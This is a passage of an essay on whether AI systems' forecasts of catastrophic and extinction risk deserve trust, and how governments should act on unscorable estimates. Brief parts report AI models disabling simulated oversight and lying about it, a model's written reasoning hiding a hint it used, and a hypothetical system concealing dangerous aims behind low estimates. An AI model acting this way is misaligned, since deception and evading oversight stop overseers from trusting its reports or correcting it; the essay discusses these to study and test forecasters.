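Karger and colleagues mention another version of the method that uses disagreement. In a study of forecasts about China, other researchers identified four schools of thought and argued that the best forecasters would be able to predict what each school would say. An organiser could do the same for AI by asking people to predict the experts' median and the superforecasters' median separately, and could score both predictions within weeks. A sceptic who correctly predicted the experts' 3% and could explain how they reached it would show that she understood the view she rejected.

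## When would an AI system's estimate deserve more trust than a person's?

AI systems now forecast short-run events about as well as skilled people, and researchers have begun to ask them about catastrophes. An AI forecaster is usually a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that makes it search the web, divide the question into parts and combine several attempts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked one how likely it is that respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. After five minutes it answered 7% and gave four reasons.

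Neither an AI system's estimate of extinction risk nor a person's can be checked against an outcome. But researchers can test an AI system in ways they can't test a superforecaster. They can ask it the same question a thousand times, erasing its memory between attempts, and change one word to see whether its answer changes.

### Results against people in 2026

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil, whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres, and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. The contest covers events no more than four months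 ahead, and the people who enter it are not necessarily the best human forecasters.

Metaculus also runs a tougher comparison, FutureEval, launched in February (Metaculus, 2026), which compares AI systems with forecasters the site has selected as professionals. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap that luck could easily explain (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. People still took the top four places in the individual ranking.

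ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, uses two kinds of question. A program writes the "dataset" questions from templates, using series such as share prices and economic statistics. The "market" questions come from sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and more of them need judgement about one-off events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from a company called Cassi AI. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the one observed about 41% of the time. The result is consistent with parity, but also with a modest advantage for either side.

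The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for the benchmark in 2024. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges that the first superforecasters and the latest models had no questions in common, so statisticians have to adjust each score for how hard the questions were. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, objects that the benchmark compares improving models with old human scores. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in this objection, but the institute concedes the point and plans a new human round for autumn 2026. Superforecasters have also lost their lead on market questions. In April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), they scored 80.3 on these questions and the nearest AI system scored 75.8. By July, Cassi's system ranked above them.

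Entrants receive the current market price with each market question, which makes their scores harder to interpret, because a system could do well on these questions largely by copying that public estimate. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted 527 forecasters on the benchmark by 11 August, of whom 442 did worse than the price they were given. None reliably beat the price after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

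The contests support the claim that AI systems and people forecast about equally well on questions that resolve within months, but they do not show that AI systems are clearly better than the best people.

### When the answer leaks into the test

Developers don't want to wait months for each result, so they often test a model on events that happened after its training data ends. This is called backtesting, and it works only if the model has no access to information about the outcomes.

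Search engines make that difficult. Daniel Paleka and others found that a date limit on a search is unreliable, because publishers update old articles and the ranking of results can reveal later events. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), who cite this work in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, instead let their model search frozen monthly snapshots of the news. Another language model had written their questions from news articles, and they found that some contained hints of the answer. When they left the hints in the training questions, the trained model became worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for them.

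*AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored slightly better than the superforecasters on two past ForecastBench rounds, with a Brier score of 0.108 against their 0.111. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results, and the lead is small enough that a few leaked answers could account for it. They also tried the system on 64 live markets, which they said were too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the market consensus.

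Choosing only resolved questions can also give away the answers. If a researcher in 2026 collects questions of the form "Will this happen by 2040?" that have already been resolved, every answer must be "yes", because a "no" cannot be confirmed until 2040.

The same kind of selection is unavoidable for extinction. Chandak and colleagues trained their model on about 52,000 questions drawn from news articles, which can be written only if humanity has survived. A model that learned to always give extinction a probability of zero would therefore have been right on any question about extinction.

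### Rare events, long horizons and new kinds of event

The contests contain few very unlikely events. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch used AI systems to write 1,499 questions that would resolve by the end of 2025 (*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, 2026). Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 on them and OpenAI's GPT-5 had 0.149, where lower is better. Both models clearly had some skill, because about 29% of the events happened and answering 29% every time would have scored about 0.207. But Bosse and colleagues had planned to discard questions with a forecast below 2% or above 98%, and kept them only because there were so few. Saying 1% when the true probability is 0.1% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.00008, less than a hundredth of the gap between the two models.

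AI systems could help fill this gap. About a thousand questions on events with a chance below 1% would be enough to show that a forecaster who never goes below 1% is overestimating them. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000, according to Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast. At those prices, a thousand forecasts would cost around $10 million from people and a few thousand dollars from AI.

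Someone also has to record the outcomes correctly. Bosse and colleagues used AI systems for this too, and a human expert who checked 100 of the answers found one "yes" that should have been "no". If that rate held for a thousand events with a true chance of 0.1% each, the record would contain about one real event and ten false ones. A forecaster who always said 1% would then look well calibrated, while one who correctly said 0.1% would seem to have badly underestimated the risk. To prevent this, people would need to check every "yes" by hand. Checking took 13 minutes a question in the study, so checking all eleven would take under two and a half hours, which seems well worth doing.

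Even a good result would cover only ordinary rare events in the near future. The end of 2100 is about 220 times as far away as the end of a four-month Metaculus Cup. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that the one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts tested only people. It describes an ideal experiment in which researchers would remove all knowledge of modern events from a model and then ask it to forecast them. This could show how quickly the model's accuracy fades over decades. The XPT found no clear link between people's short-run accuracy and their forecasts for 2100, and these contests give no reason to assume one for AI systems.

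Forecasters are particularly weak at predicting progress in AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. Some experts regard the misses as one large error, since all AI abilities tend to advance together. Others suspect that starting from past frequencies, which works well elsewhere, fails for AI. If they are right, training a model on thousands of ordinary questions would strengthen its reliance on past frequencies and mislead it about AI progress.

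Forecasters of extinction also depend heavily on conditional questions, such as how likely extinction is if people lose control of an AI system. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are now using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, then compare a forecast with how often the outcome occurred. A game could also produce a large number of destroyed civilisations to count, which history can't. Nobody knows how far forecasting skill in such a game would carry over to the real world.

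### Looking for contradictions

In 2023 the computer scientists Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed a way to test AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knows. They looked for answers that could not all be right. OpenAI's GPT-4, for instance, forecast that sports records would get worse as well as better over time, but a record cannot get worse.

The simplest check asks for the probability p that an event will happen and, separately, for the probability q that it won't. The two should add up to 1, so the size of the violation is

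|p + q − 1|

Paleka and a larger group later measured violations by the profit that someone could make from them, as in a Dutch book. Suppose an opponent replaces the model's two answers with a consistent pair, r and 1 − r, and the logarithmic rule scores both sides. If she chooses r well, she beats the model by the same amount whatever happens:

guaranteed gain = −2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

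| Event happens (p) | Event does not happen (q) | Distance from 100% | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 47% | 2 points | 0.0004 |
| 3% | 95% | 2 points | 0.0026 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 0.09 points | 0.0005 |

The gain is larger in the middle row than in the top one because the ratio of 5% to 3% is larger than the ratio of 53% to 51%. In the bottom row, the model's answers are inconsistent by a factor of ten, since a 99.9% chance of survival implies a 0.1% chance of extinction. Yet this inconsistency looks small on both measures. Anyone who checks estimates of extinction should therefore also compare the implied probabilities as a ratio.

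Another check uses the rule for conditional probability:

P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B)

Suppose a model gives a 5% chance to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and a 20% chance to extinction if that catastrophe happens. It should then give a 1% chance to extinction through such a catastrophe. If it answers 3% when asked directly, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, but this check doesn't show which.

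Consistency goes with accuracy to some extent. Paleka's group found that measures of this kind correlated with models' later Brier scores. Chandak and colleagues found that training a model on the outcomes of news events also made its long-term predictions much more consistent. But more capable models probably do better on both measures for the same underlying reasons, so removing a model's contradictions wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate. For example, a model that answered 50% to every question would pass the first check perfectly.

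### Two coherent forecasters, 0.01% and 30%

Coherence also puts almost no limit on how high or low a risk estimate can be. Suppose two AI systems consider four possible histories of this century, exactly one of which will happen.

| What happens by 2100 | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds AI more capable than people | 20% | 20% |
| Somebody does, and there is no AI catastrophe | 79.6% | 40% |
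| AI kills over a tenth of humanity, but some people survive | 0.39% | 10% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.01% | 30% |

Each column adds up to 100%, which is all that coherence requires, and every other answer follows by addition and division. The first system puts the chance of any AI catastrophe at 0.4%, and the chance of extinction if one occurs at 2.5%. The second system's figures are 40% and 75%. Multiplying each pair gives 0.01% and 30% again, so both systems pass the conditional check and any other check of this kind.

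The two systems could also give identical answers to every question in the Metaculus Cup and on ForecastBench. They would then have the same track record and both be perfectly consistent, even though one's estimate of the probability of extinction would be 3,000 times the other's. A contradiction is a reason to distrust an estimate, but consistency is very little help in deciding which of these two to believe.

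### What AI systems have estimated so far

The most systematic effort is the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced on 11 September. Every week, several leading language models estimate the probabilities of the same set of catastrophes. Each model researches them online on its own and submits its estimates with a short explanation and its main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

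*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives some of the first results. The models' estimates of the chance that AI kills about a billion people were under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Their estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 was 8.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute had put similar questions to a panel of people. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' estimates of the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing over 10% of the world's population, which were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

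AIRO's questions range from the loss of a thousand lives, or a billion pounds, to the death of a tenth of humanity. Harford sees an advantage in this range, because people can observe the smaller losses and might learn something from them about the larger ones. That seems right for checking whether a model generally exaggerates, but extrapolating from thousands of deaths to billions raises the same tail problem that affects estimates of war.

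The British newspaper the Independent asked another automated forecaster how likely AI is to end humanity within ten years. Felesteen's *بماذا أجاب الذكاء الاصطناعي حين سُئل عن احتمال إنهاء البشرية خلال عقد؟* reports that the forecaster put the chance at 0.85%, after considering the question from 41 angles and running 108 searches. It reportedly drew on 52 million data points, but none of them can have been a human extinction, so their number is little evidence that the answer is accurate. Anyone can now produce such figures. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes a broadcast in which Metaculus's director of product asked the site's new tool whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100.

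None of these exercises validates a probability of extinction. AIRO is a well-designed public record of what leading models estimate and how those estimates change. A sound study would also have to show that the same models are calibrated on events with probabilities below 1%, and that their answers depend on evidence about the risk rather than on the question's wording or other people's estimates. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for extinction.

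### Is the model repeating what it has read?

A person who has never seen a survey about AI and extinction can at least give an independent opinion, but a language model's training data probably includes many of the published estimates, and a system that searches the web can find the rest. AIRO's figures are of the same order as those of the institute's experts. The models may have reached similar figures by weighing the evidence, or they may have found the experts' figures and stayed close to them. ForecastBench's entrants could copy a market price, and a model estimating extinction risk can copy the published medians in the same way.

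Researchers could measure this by planting a false estimate. They could give a model a set of sources in which the latest survey's median is 0.3%, then run it again with 3% in the same place. If the model's own estimate doubles when the planted number rises tenfold, the planted number has a weight of

ln 2 / ln 10 = 0.30

on a logarithmic scale. A weight near 1 would mean that the model was simply passing on the survey. The test would not remove what the model had absorbed in training, so a low weight would be only partly reassuring.

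An AI system's estimate may also depend on how the question is worded. Changing the form of the question has shifted people's answers about extinction by a factor of hundreds of thousands, and language models learn from text that people wrote. Instructions about which view to take can also change a model's estimates. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that a model asked to forecast as someone who expects very fast progress raises its estimates on every question about AI, without really working out what that view implies. A user who wants a high number can therefore get one by asking for a worried persona.

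A stable answer is not necessarily a better one, because a model that had memorised the figure of 3% would give it in every format and pass any rewording test. Researchers would need to combine rewording with planted estimates to tell a considered answer from a memorised one.

Running a model many times adds less than it seems to. If n estimates have errors of the same size, and any two errors have a correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

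n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. A hundred runs of one model with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent estimates. Five models from different companies with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7. These correlations are only illustrative, but companies train their models on much of the same text, so the errors are unlikely to be independent. As with people who score one another, averaging can't remove a mistake that they all share. Numbers alone didn't help the bots in FutureEval either. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points a question, far more than the ten best bots did.

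### The developer's interest in the answer

The companies that build the best models also sell them, so a model's estimate of extinction risk from AI is an estimate about its developer's own product. The developer decides how to train the model to answer questions on sensitive subjects, and can change this without telling anyone outside the company. We would hesitate to accept a drug company's private estimate of its own drug's side effects.

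It is hard to know whether AI developers benefit more from low estimates or high ones. A low estimate might reassure customers and regulators, but a high one might suggest that the technology is very powerful, and Harford remarks that predictions of doom have brought the industry much attention. Some developers' employees publicly give far higher figures than the automated forecasters do. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, about twelve times the figure from the Independent's test. So at least some automated estimates don't simply repeat the figures of the most worried people in the industry, but this doesn't show that training had no effect on the estimates.

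Outsiders can look for signs that a developer has influenced its model's estimates. They can compare models from companies with different public positions, and compare a model's answers about AI with its answers about nuclear war, in which its developer has less of a stake. They can also run an old version and a new one on the same set of sources. If the new version gives a lower estimate for AI but not for other risks, the developer's training is a plausible cause.

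An AI system's estimate of the risk from AI is also harder to trust if the system could itself be dangerous. A human expert may be biased about AI but is not a source of the risk being estimated. Suppose a harmless model would give a low estimate nine times in ten, while a model concealing dangerous aims would always give one. The dangerous model is then about 1.1 times as likely to give a low estimate, so a low estimate offers no reassurance. This problem arises only if a system has such aims and can hide them, and much of the worry about extinction concerns later systems than today's.

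### What people can check without an outcome

In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay reissued by AI as Normal Technology in 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these probabilities do not come from any validated method and that forecasters owe an explanation to whoever uses their numbers. An AI system can give an explanation of any length, and the reader can check parts of it.

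The sources are the easiest part of an AI system's estimate to check. Bosse and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3 Pro tended to rely on snippets from search results without opening the source to see whether it was acceptable. A reader who follows the links can catch such errors.

Checking the reasoning takes longer but can reveal more. The system gave four reasons for its forecast about colds: over 200 viruses cause them, the project's own schedule left little time for trials, few people would use a nasal spray regularly, and nobody measures colds well enough to confirm a fall by half. A doctor could check each of these. The explanation also included, in passing, the assumption that AI would not dramatically accelerate science. A reader might well dispute that assumption and could ask for a new forecast without it. But the reader could not check the final step from the four reasons to 7%,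 and an estimate of extinction risk depends mostly on that step.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, points out that a machine has time to ground almost every part of a forecast in past frequencies and detailed analysis. One system read election results in Amharic from official documents to answer a question about Ethiopia. The essay also acknowledges that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability and rely too much on their own reasoning. In one of Bosse and colleagues' experiments, dividing a question into parts improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. Extinction has few relevant past frequencies, so a machine's extra time for research helps less there.

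A written explanation may also leave out what produced the estimate. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that when they slipped a hint into a question and the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used it, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may disclose more, but if an explanation cites no survey, a reader still cannot conclude that no survey influenced the estimate. This is another reason to test the system with false surveys.

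A forecaster can also state in advance what would change her estimate, and by how much. It is hard to hold a person to this, because she may forget or have other reasons for changing her mind. Researchers can give the stated event to a fresh copy of a model as if it had happened, and see whether the estimate moves as promised. AIRO's weekly forecasts allow a related check on whether the estimates move too much. If a forecaster is coherent, her successive changes are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to the uncertainty she started with. For an estimate p that will eventually go to 0 or 1,

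expected sum of squared changes = p(1 − p)

For p = 0.5% this is about 0.005. There are about 224 weeks from AIRO's launch to the end of 2030. If the estimate rose or fell by half a percentage point every week, the squared changes would add up to 0.0056, more than a coherent forecaster should expect over the whole period. Frequent changes of that size would suggest that the models were reacting to noise in the news or in their own sampling. But an estimate that never changed would pass this test, and so would a model that ignored important evidence.

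### Does debate help people judge what they cannot verify?

Some researchers hope AI systems can help people check each other's reasoning. In an experiment that Akbir Khan and colleagues published in 2024, two language models argued for opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Julian Michael and colleagues had earlier compared debates between two people with advice from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with debates and 74% with a single adviser.

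This is good evidence that hearing both sides helps a person who lacks information that the debaters have. Both debaters could quote the story, which made false claims about it risky. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models as judges. Debate again beat a single adviser, but when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, it gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

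An argument about extinction resembles those harder cases. Neither side knows the outcome, and researchers can't count how often the judges chose correctly. Eight weeks of debate between human sceptics and worried experts hardly changed their estimates. A debate between AI systems might also leave estimates almost unchanged, or the more persuasive system might win regardless of which side it argued.

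Criticising estimates is a more modest goal, because a critic only has to find a flaw, which the reader can then confirm. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2022 that people noticed more faults in written summaries when a model had criticised the summaries first. An AI critic could check a forecast of extinction for a misread source, a double-counted probability, or a planted survey median. If it found one, readers would have good reason to set the estimate aside, whether a person or a machine had produced it, but they would still not know the right number.

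## Should governments act on estimates that cannot be scored?

Governments have to decide what to do about advanced AI without knowing which estimate of the risk is right. Some critics would keep the estimates out of the decision, while many forecasters would use them. Others would use them only as ranges, or only with a statement of how much confidence they deserve. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) developed the idea of such statements for national security in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*.

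### What a government owes the people it restricts

In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue from a principle of liberal democracy that a government should not restrict people because of a controversial belief that "reasonable people can reject". A government that bans something owes people an explanation that a publisher of horse-racing odds does not, because people can ignore the odds but not the ban. If the ban rests on a probability, the forecaster has to provide the explanation.

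Their example is a limit on open AI models, which anyone can download and run. Such a limit would take something valuable from the companies and people who use these models, in order to reduce a risk that may not exist.

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters have no adequate explanation for their estimates. They report that the written reasons of the XPT's participants contained speculation rather than quantitative models. One idea was that an AI system might cool the planet to help its computers run and accidentally kill everyone. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from about zero to 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a good track record on ordinary events cannot replace an explanation.

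They also worry about what a government would do with such an estimate. Even a 1% chance of billions of deaths means tens of millions of expected deaths, which could seem to justify stopping AI development altogether. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They still see a role for forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on those.

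The demand for an explanation is reasonable, but the rule about ranges is stricter than it sounds. The estimates start near zero, so a policy acceptable across the whole range must be worth having even if it prevents no extinction. A duty to report serious AI accidents might pass because it would also help with ordinary failures, but a costly precaution against extinction alone would fail, however high the other estimates were. The rule therefore makes the decision depend on the lowest estimate, which nobody has validated either.

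### The case for stating a number anyway

Forecasters reply that a government still has to judge the risk even if it refuses to put a number on it. A minister who takes no action on AI because the risk is "negligible" has also made an estimate, but nobody can tell whether she means one in a thousand or one in a billion. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what percentages they attached to common phrases about likelihood, their answers varied widely.

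Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving an estimate themselves. They say Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism about technology, which implies a limit of about 0.015%.

Numbers also expose mistakes that words hide. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. She gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid, and says such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These figures contradict one another, because

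1% × 0.1% = 0.001%

That is one in 100,000, already ten times her total. Nobody could have found the contradiction if she had used the words "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried" instead of numbers.

Stated probabilities can also show people disagreements that a word like "probably" might hide. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe how President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95%, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. When Obama asked about the gap, Morell explained that the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

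Forecasters can also revise a number in public as events unfold. On Metaculus, the forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 stood at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. The invasion settled the question, so those forecasts could be scored. If forecasts of extinction rose from 1% to 2%, we would learn that forecasters had become more worried, but not whether their increased worry was justified.

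Some people fear that precise numbers will give decision makers a false sense of certainty. Researchers have rarely tested such claims rigorously, according to *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017).

The forecasters seem right that numbers improve a discussion among decision-makers, but they have not shown that a number can justify a restriction. Obama learned most from Morell's reason for saying 60%, which he could weigh himself. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept forecasts in such a discussion if forecasters explain their methods and evidence, but would have governments ignore bare survey averages. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether an expert estimate of 3% is by itself a reason to restrict anyone.

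### How much confidence does a probability deserve?

Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish probability, an estimate of how likely something is, from confidence, the analyst's view of how sound the basis for that estimate is. An analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning because a rigorous study shows an even race, or because she knows nothing about the candidates. The probability is the same, but the first estimate deserves more confidence.

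A high probability can also come with low confidence. In 2007, the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme, but that he could say so only "with low confidence" because his analysts had found no other part of the programme. Bush decided not to strike the reactor, since his policy required evidence of an imminent threat.

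Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three tests:

- **Reliability of the evidence:** how far the estimate rests on evidence about this case rather than on what the analyst believed beforehand.
- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how widely the plausible estimates differ.
- **Responsiveness to new information:** how far the estimate would be likely to move if analysts studied the question longer, with the time and money they actually have.

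They tested these distinctions on 223 national security officials. In one hypothetical case, analysts gave a 60% or 75% chance that rebels were holding hostages in a compound. The description also varied how much reliable evidence the analysts had, how much they disagreed, and whether more study could change their view. Each of these three factors affected how officials judged the decisions. The experiment shows that officials can use the distinctions, but not that doing so improves their decisions.

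Supporters of ranges want the estimate itself to include some of this information. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that experts should tell decision makers candidly what they do and don't know. A single figure of 3% does not show how widely the XPT's AI experts disagreed.

In a separate article on the bin Laden case, however, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range can always be condensed into a single probability. Obama heard estimates from 30% or 40% up to 95% and said he found the discussion confusing. If he had thought 40% and 95% equally credible, he should have acted as if the chance were 67.5%. Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that statements of confidence are most useful when they show a decision maker how much the estimate might change.

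That seems right for choosing whether to act today, but a range still matters for public consent, as they recognise in their other paper. Most American criminal trials require a unanimous jury, and a government that overrides many informed dissenters will find its decision harder to defend.

### Asteroids and AI on the three tests

| Test | Impact by an asteroid over 140 metres across | Extinction caused by AI |
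|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the evidence | High: telescope surveys and calculated orbits | Low: mostly the forecaster's earlier beliefs |
| Range of opinion | 1 to 50 in 100,000 per year | 0.25% to 12% by 2100 for the middle half of the XPT's AI experts |
| Responsiveness to new information | High: astronomers can find an asteroid and predict its path | Low so far: debate and short-run questions moved few people |

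The two cases differ most clearly in their evidence, although the evidence on asteroids is strong only for the chance of an impact, not the chance of extinction.

The ranges of opinion on asteroid and AI risk differ less than one might expect. The highest asteroid estimate is 50 times the lowest, and the 75th percentile of the AI experts' estimates is 48 times the 25th. But the asteroid range includes every estimate in a collection that goes back to 1941, while the AI range leaves out half of the experts and all of the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite Friedman and Zeckhauser, conclude that AI estimates do badly on both evidence and range of opinion.

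On the third test, Friedman and Zeckhauser count an estimate as firmer if more study is unlikely to change it, so AI estimates do better than asteroid estimates. The sceptics and worried experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute brought together hardly changed their estimates, and expected little from short-run questions. That stability is no reason to trust either side's number, but it does mean that a government waiting for better estimates may gain nothing by waiting. A large research programme might still change people's estimates more.

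Waiting for more evidence can be worthwhile with asteroids. If astronomers tracked every large object near Earth, they could either rule out most of the danger or predict the date of an impact. A government therefore has good reason to pay for telescopes before a defence system.

### When is a precaution worth its cost?

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p if nobody takes a certain precaution. The precaution costs C and removes a share r of the risk, and the catastrophe would cause a loss L. The expected benefit is p × r × L, so the precaution is worth its cost when

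p > C / (r × L)

If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and a precaution costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk, the precaution is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is above 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. The superforecasters' estimate, rounded to 0.4%, is below that threshold and gives an expected benefit of only 0.4 units. With the AI experts' estimate of 3%, the expected benefit is 3 units, which justifies the precaution.

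| Cost of the precaution | Threshold | Decision at 0.4% | Decision at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 0.1% | Take it | Take it |
| 1 unit | 1% | Reject it | Take it |
| 5 units | 5% | Reject it | Reject it |

With these figures, the dispute between the two groups matters only for precautions that cost between 0.4 and 3 units. A government could adopt cheaper ones and reject more expensive ones without deciding which group is right.

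A minister who thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right should use their mean, 1.7%, and take the precaution that costs 1 unit. She should take it even if she gives the experts only a 24% chance of being right, because the weighted mean is still just above 1%.

She might also wait for more evidence. If she thinks the estimates equally credible, acting now has an expected net benefit of 0.7 units. If she could learn from a study which estimate was right before she decided, she would act only if it was the 3% estimate, and the expected net benefit would rise to 1 unit. Such a study would be worth at most 0.3 units, and one that settled only part of the question would be worth less.

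The effect of the precaution is as hard to check as the probability. If the precaution removes 1% of the risk instead of 10%, the threshold rises to 10% and both groups should reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If they are right, no estimate of the probability could justify restrictions on these grounds.

A reader of their essay pointed out another trap, which is that a forecast may already assume that people will take precautions. Suppose the risk is 3% if governments do nothing and 0.3% if they adopt a measure that costs 10 units and removes nine-tenths of it. A forecaster who is 90% sure they will adopt it should report

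0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.57%

The threshold for this measure is 10 / (0.9 × 1,000), or about 1.1%. A government that compared it with the published 0.57% would drop the measure and leave the risk at 3%. The government needs to compare the threshold with the probability of catastrophe if it does nothing. The reader doubted that anyone could define "doing nothing" for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of making them useful.

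### Does uncertainty cut both ways?

Another reader objected that if the forecasts are unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase the risk. The reader agreed that policies should do some good if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do some good if it is high.

The objection is right that an unreliable estimate doesn't imply a low risk. A high reading from a broken thermometer doesn't show whether a patient has a fever, so the doctor has to go by whatever else she knows. Likewise, a government that discards estimates of both 0.4% and 3% must still decide whether to pay for the precaution, and in doing so it treats the risk as above or below 1%.

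Uncertainty also does not show that the risk is high. An unsupported forecast of an alien landing would be no reason to prepare for one, and a government needs evidence about AI to treat it differently.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes laboratory experiments in which AI models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. A government could cite such results to explain why it requires safety tests, without citing anyone's probability of extinction. But the results don't establish how much the tests should cost, so the government would still need some view of the probability to justify an expensive measure.

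Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. Criminal courts work in a similar way. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that jurors should not convict someone merely because guilt seems very likely, since a conviction also requires concrete evidence. In classical decision theory, by contrast, a 3% chance counts the same whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak.

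The burden of proof protects people from unjustified restrictions, but it sometimes leaves a real danger unaddressed. Courts accept this kind of error when they acquit some guilty defendants, but no single acquittal could lead to human extinction. It seems reasonable to demand strong evidence for a ban on AI development and much less for a duty to report accidents. How much risk to accept in return for freedom is a political choice that the unreliability of the forecasts doesn't settle.

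### What official bodies publish

Bengio and colleagues give no probability in their section on loss of control, which they define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They report that some experts consider this implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences could include extinction. They attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

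More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Kapoor was in its writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser, though the report doesn't necessarily reflect any one contributor's views. For AI capabilities, the writers did use forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. This is close to the division that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

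Other bodies publish probabilities with a statement of confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe guidelines from two American intelligence bodies that tie phrases about likelihood to percentages and call for a separate level of confidence. They complain that these levels mix several things, such as the number of sources and the gaps in what analysts know. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change asks its authors to judge the quality of the evidence and the extent of expert agreement separately, which matches the first two of the three tests.

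The UK government publishes likelihood ranges for the country's most serious risks in its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), which came out in July. For an earlier edition, departments estimated a percentage for each scenario and converted it to a score from 1 to 5, according to the government's *Risk assessment methodology*. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the current bands, which run from under 0.2% to over 25%. They cover the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and the next two for deliberate attacks. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen, for example, has a likelihood of 5–25%.

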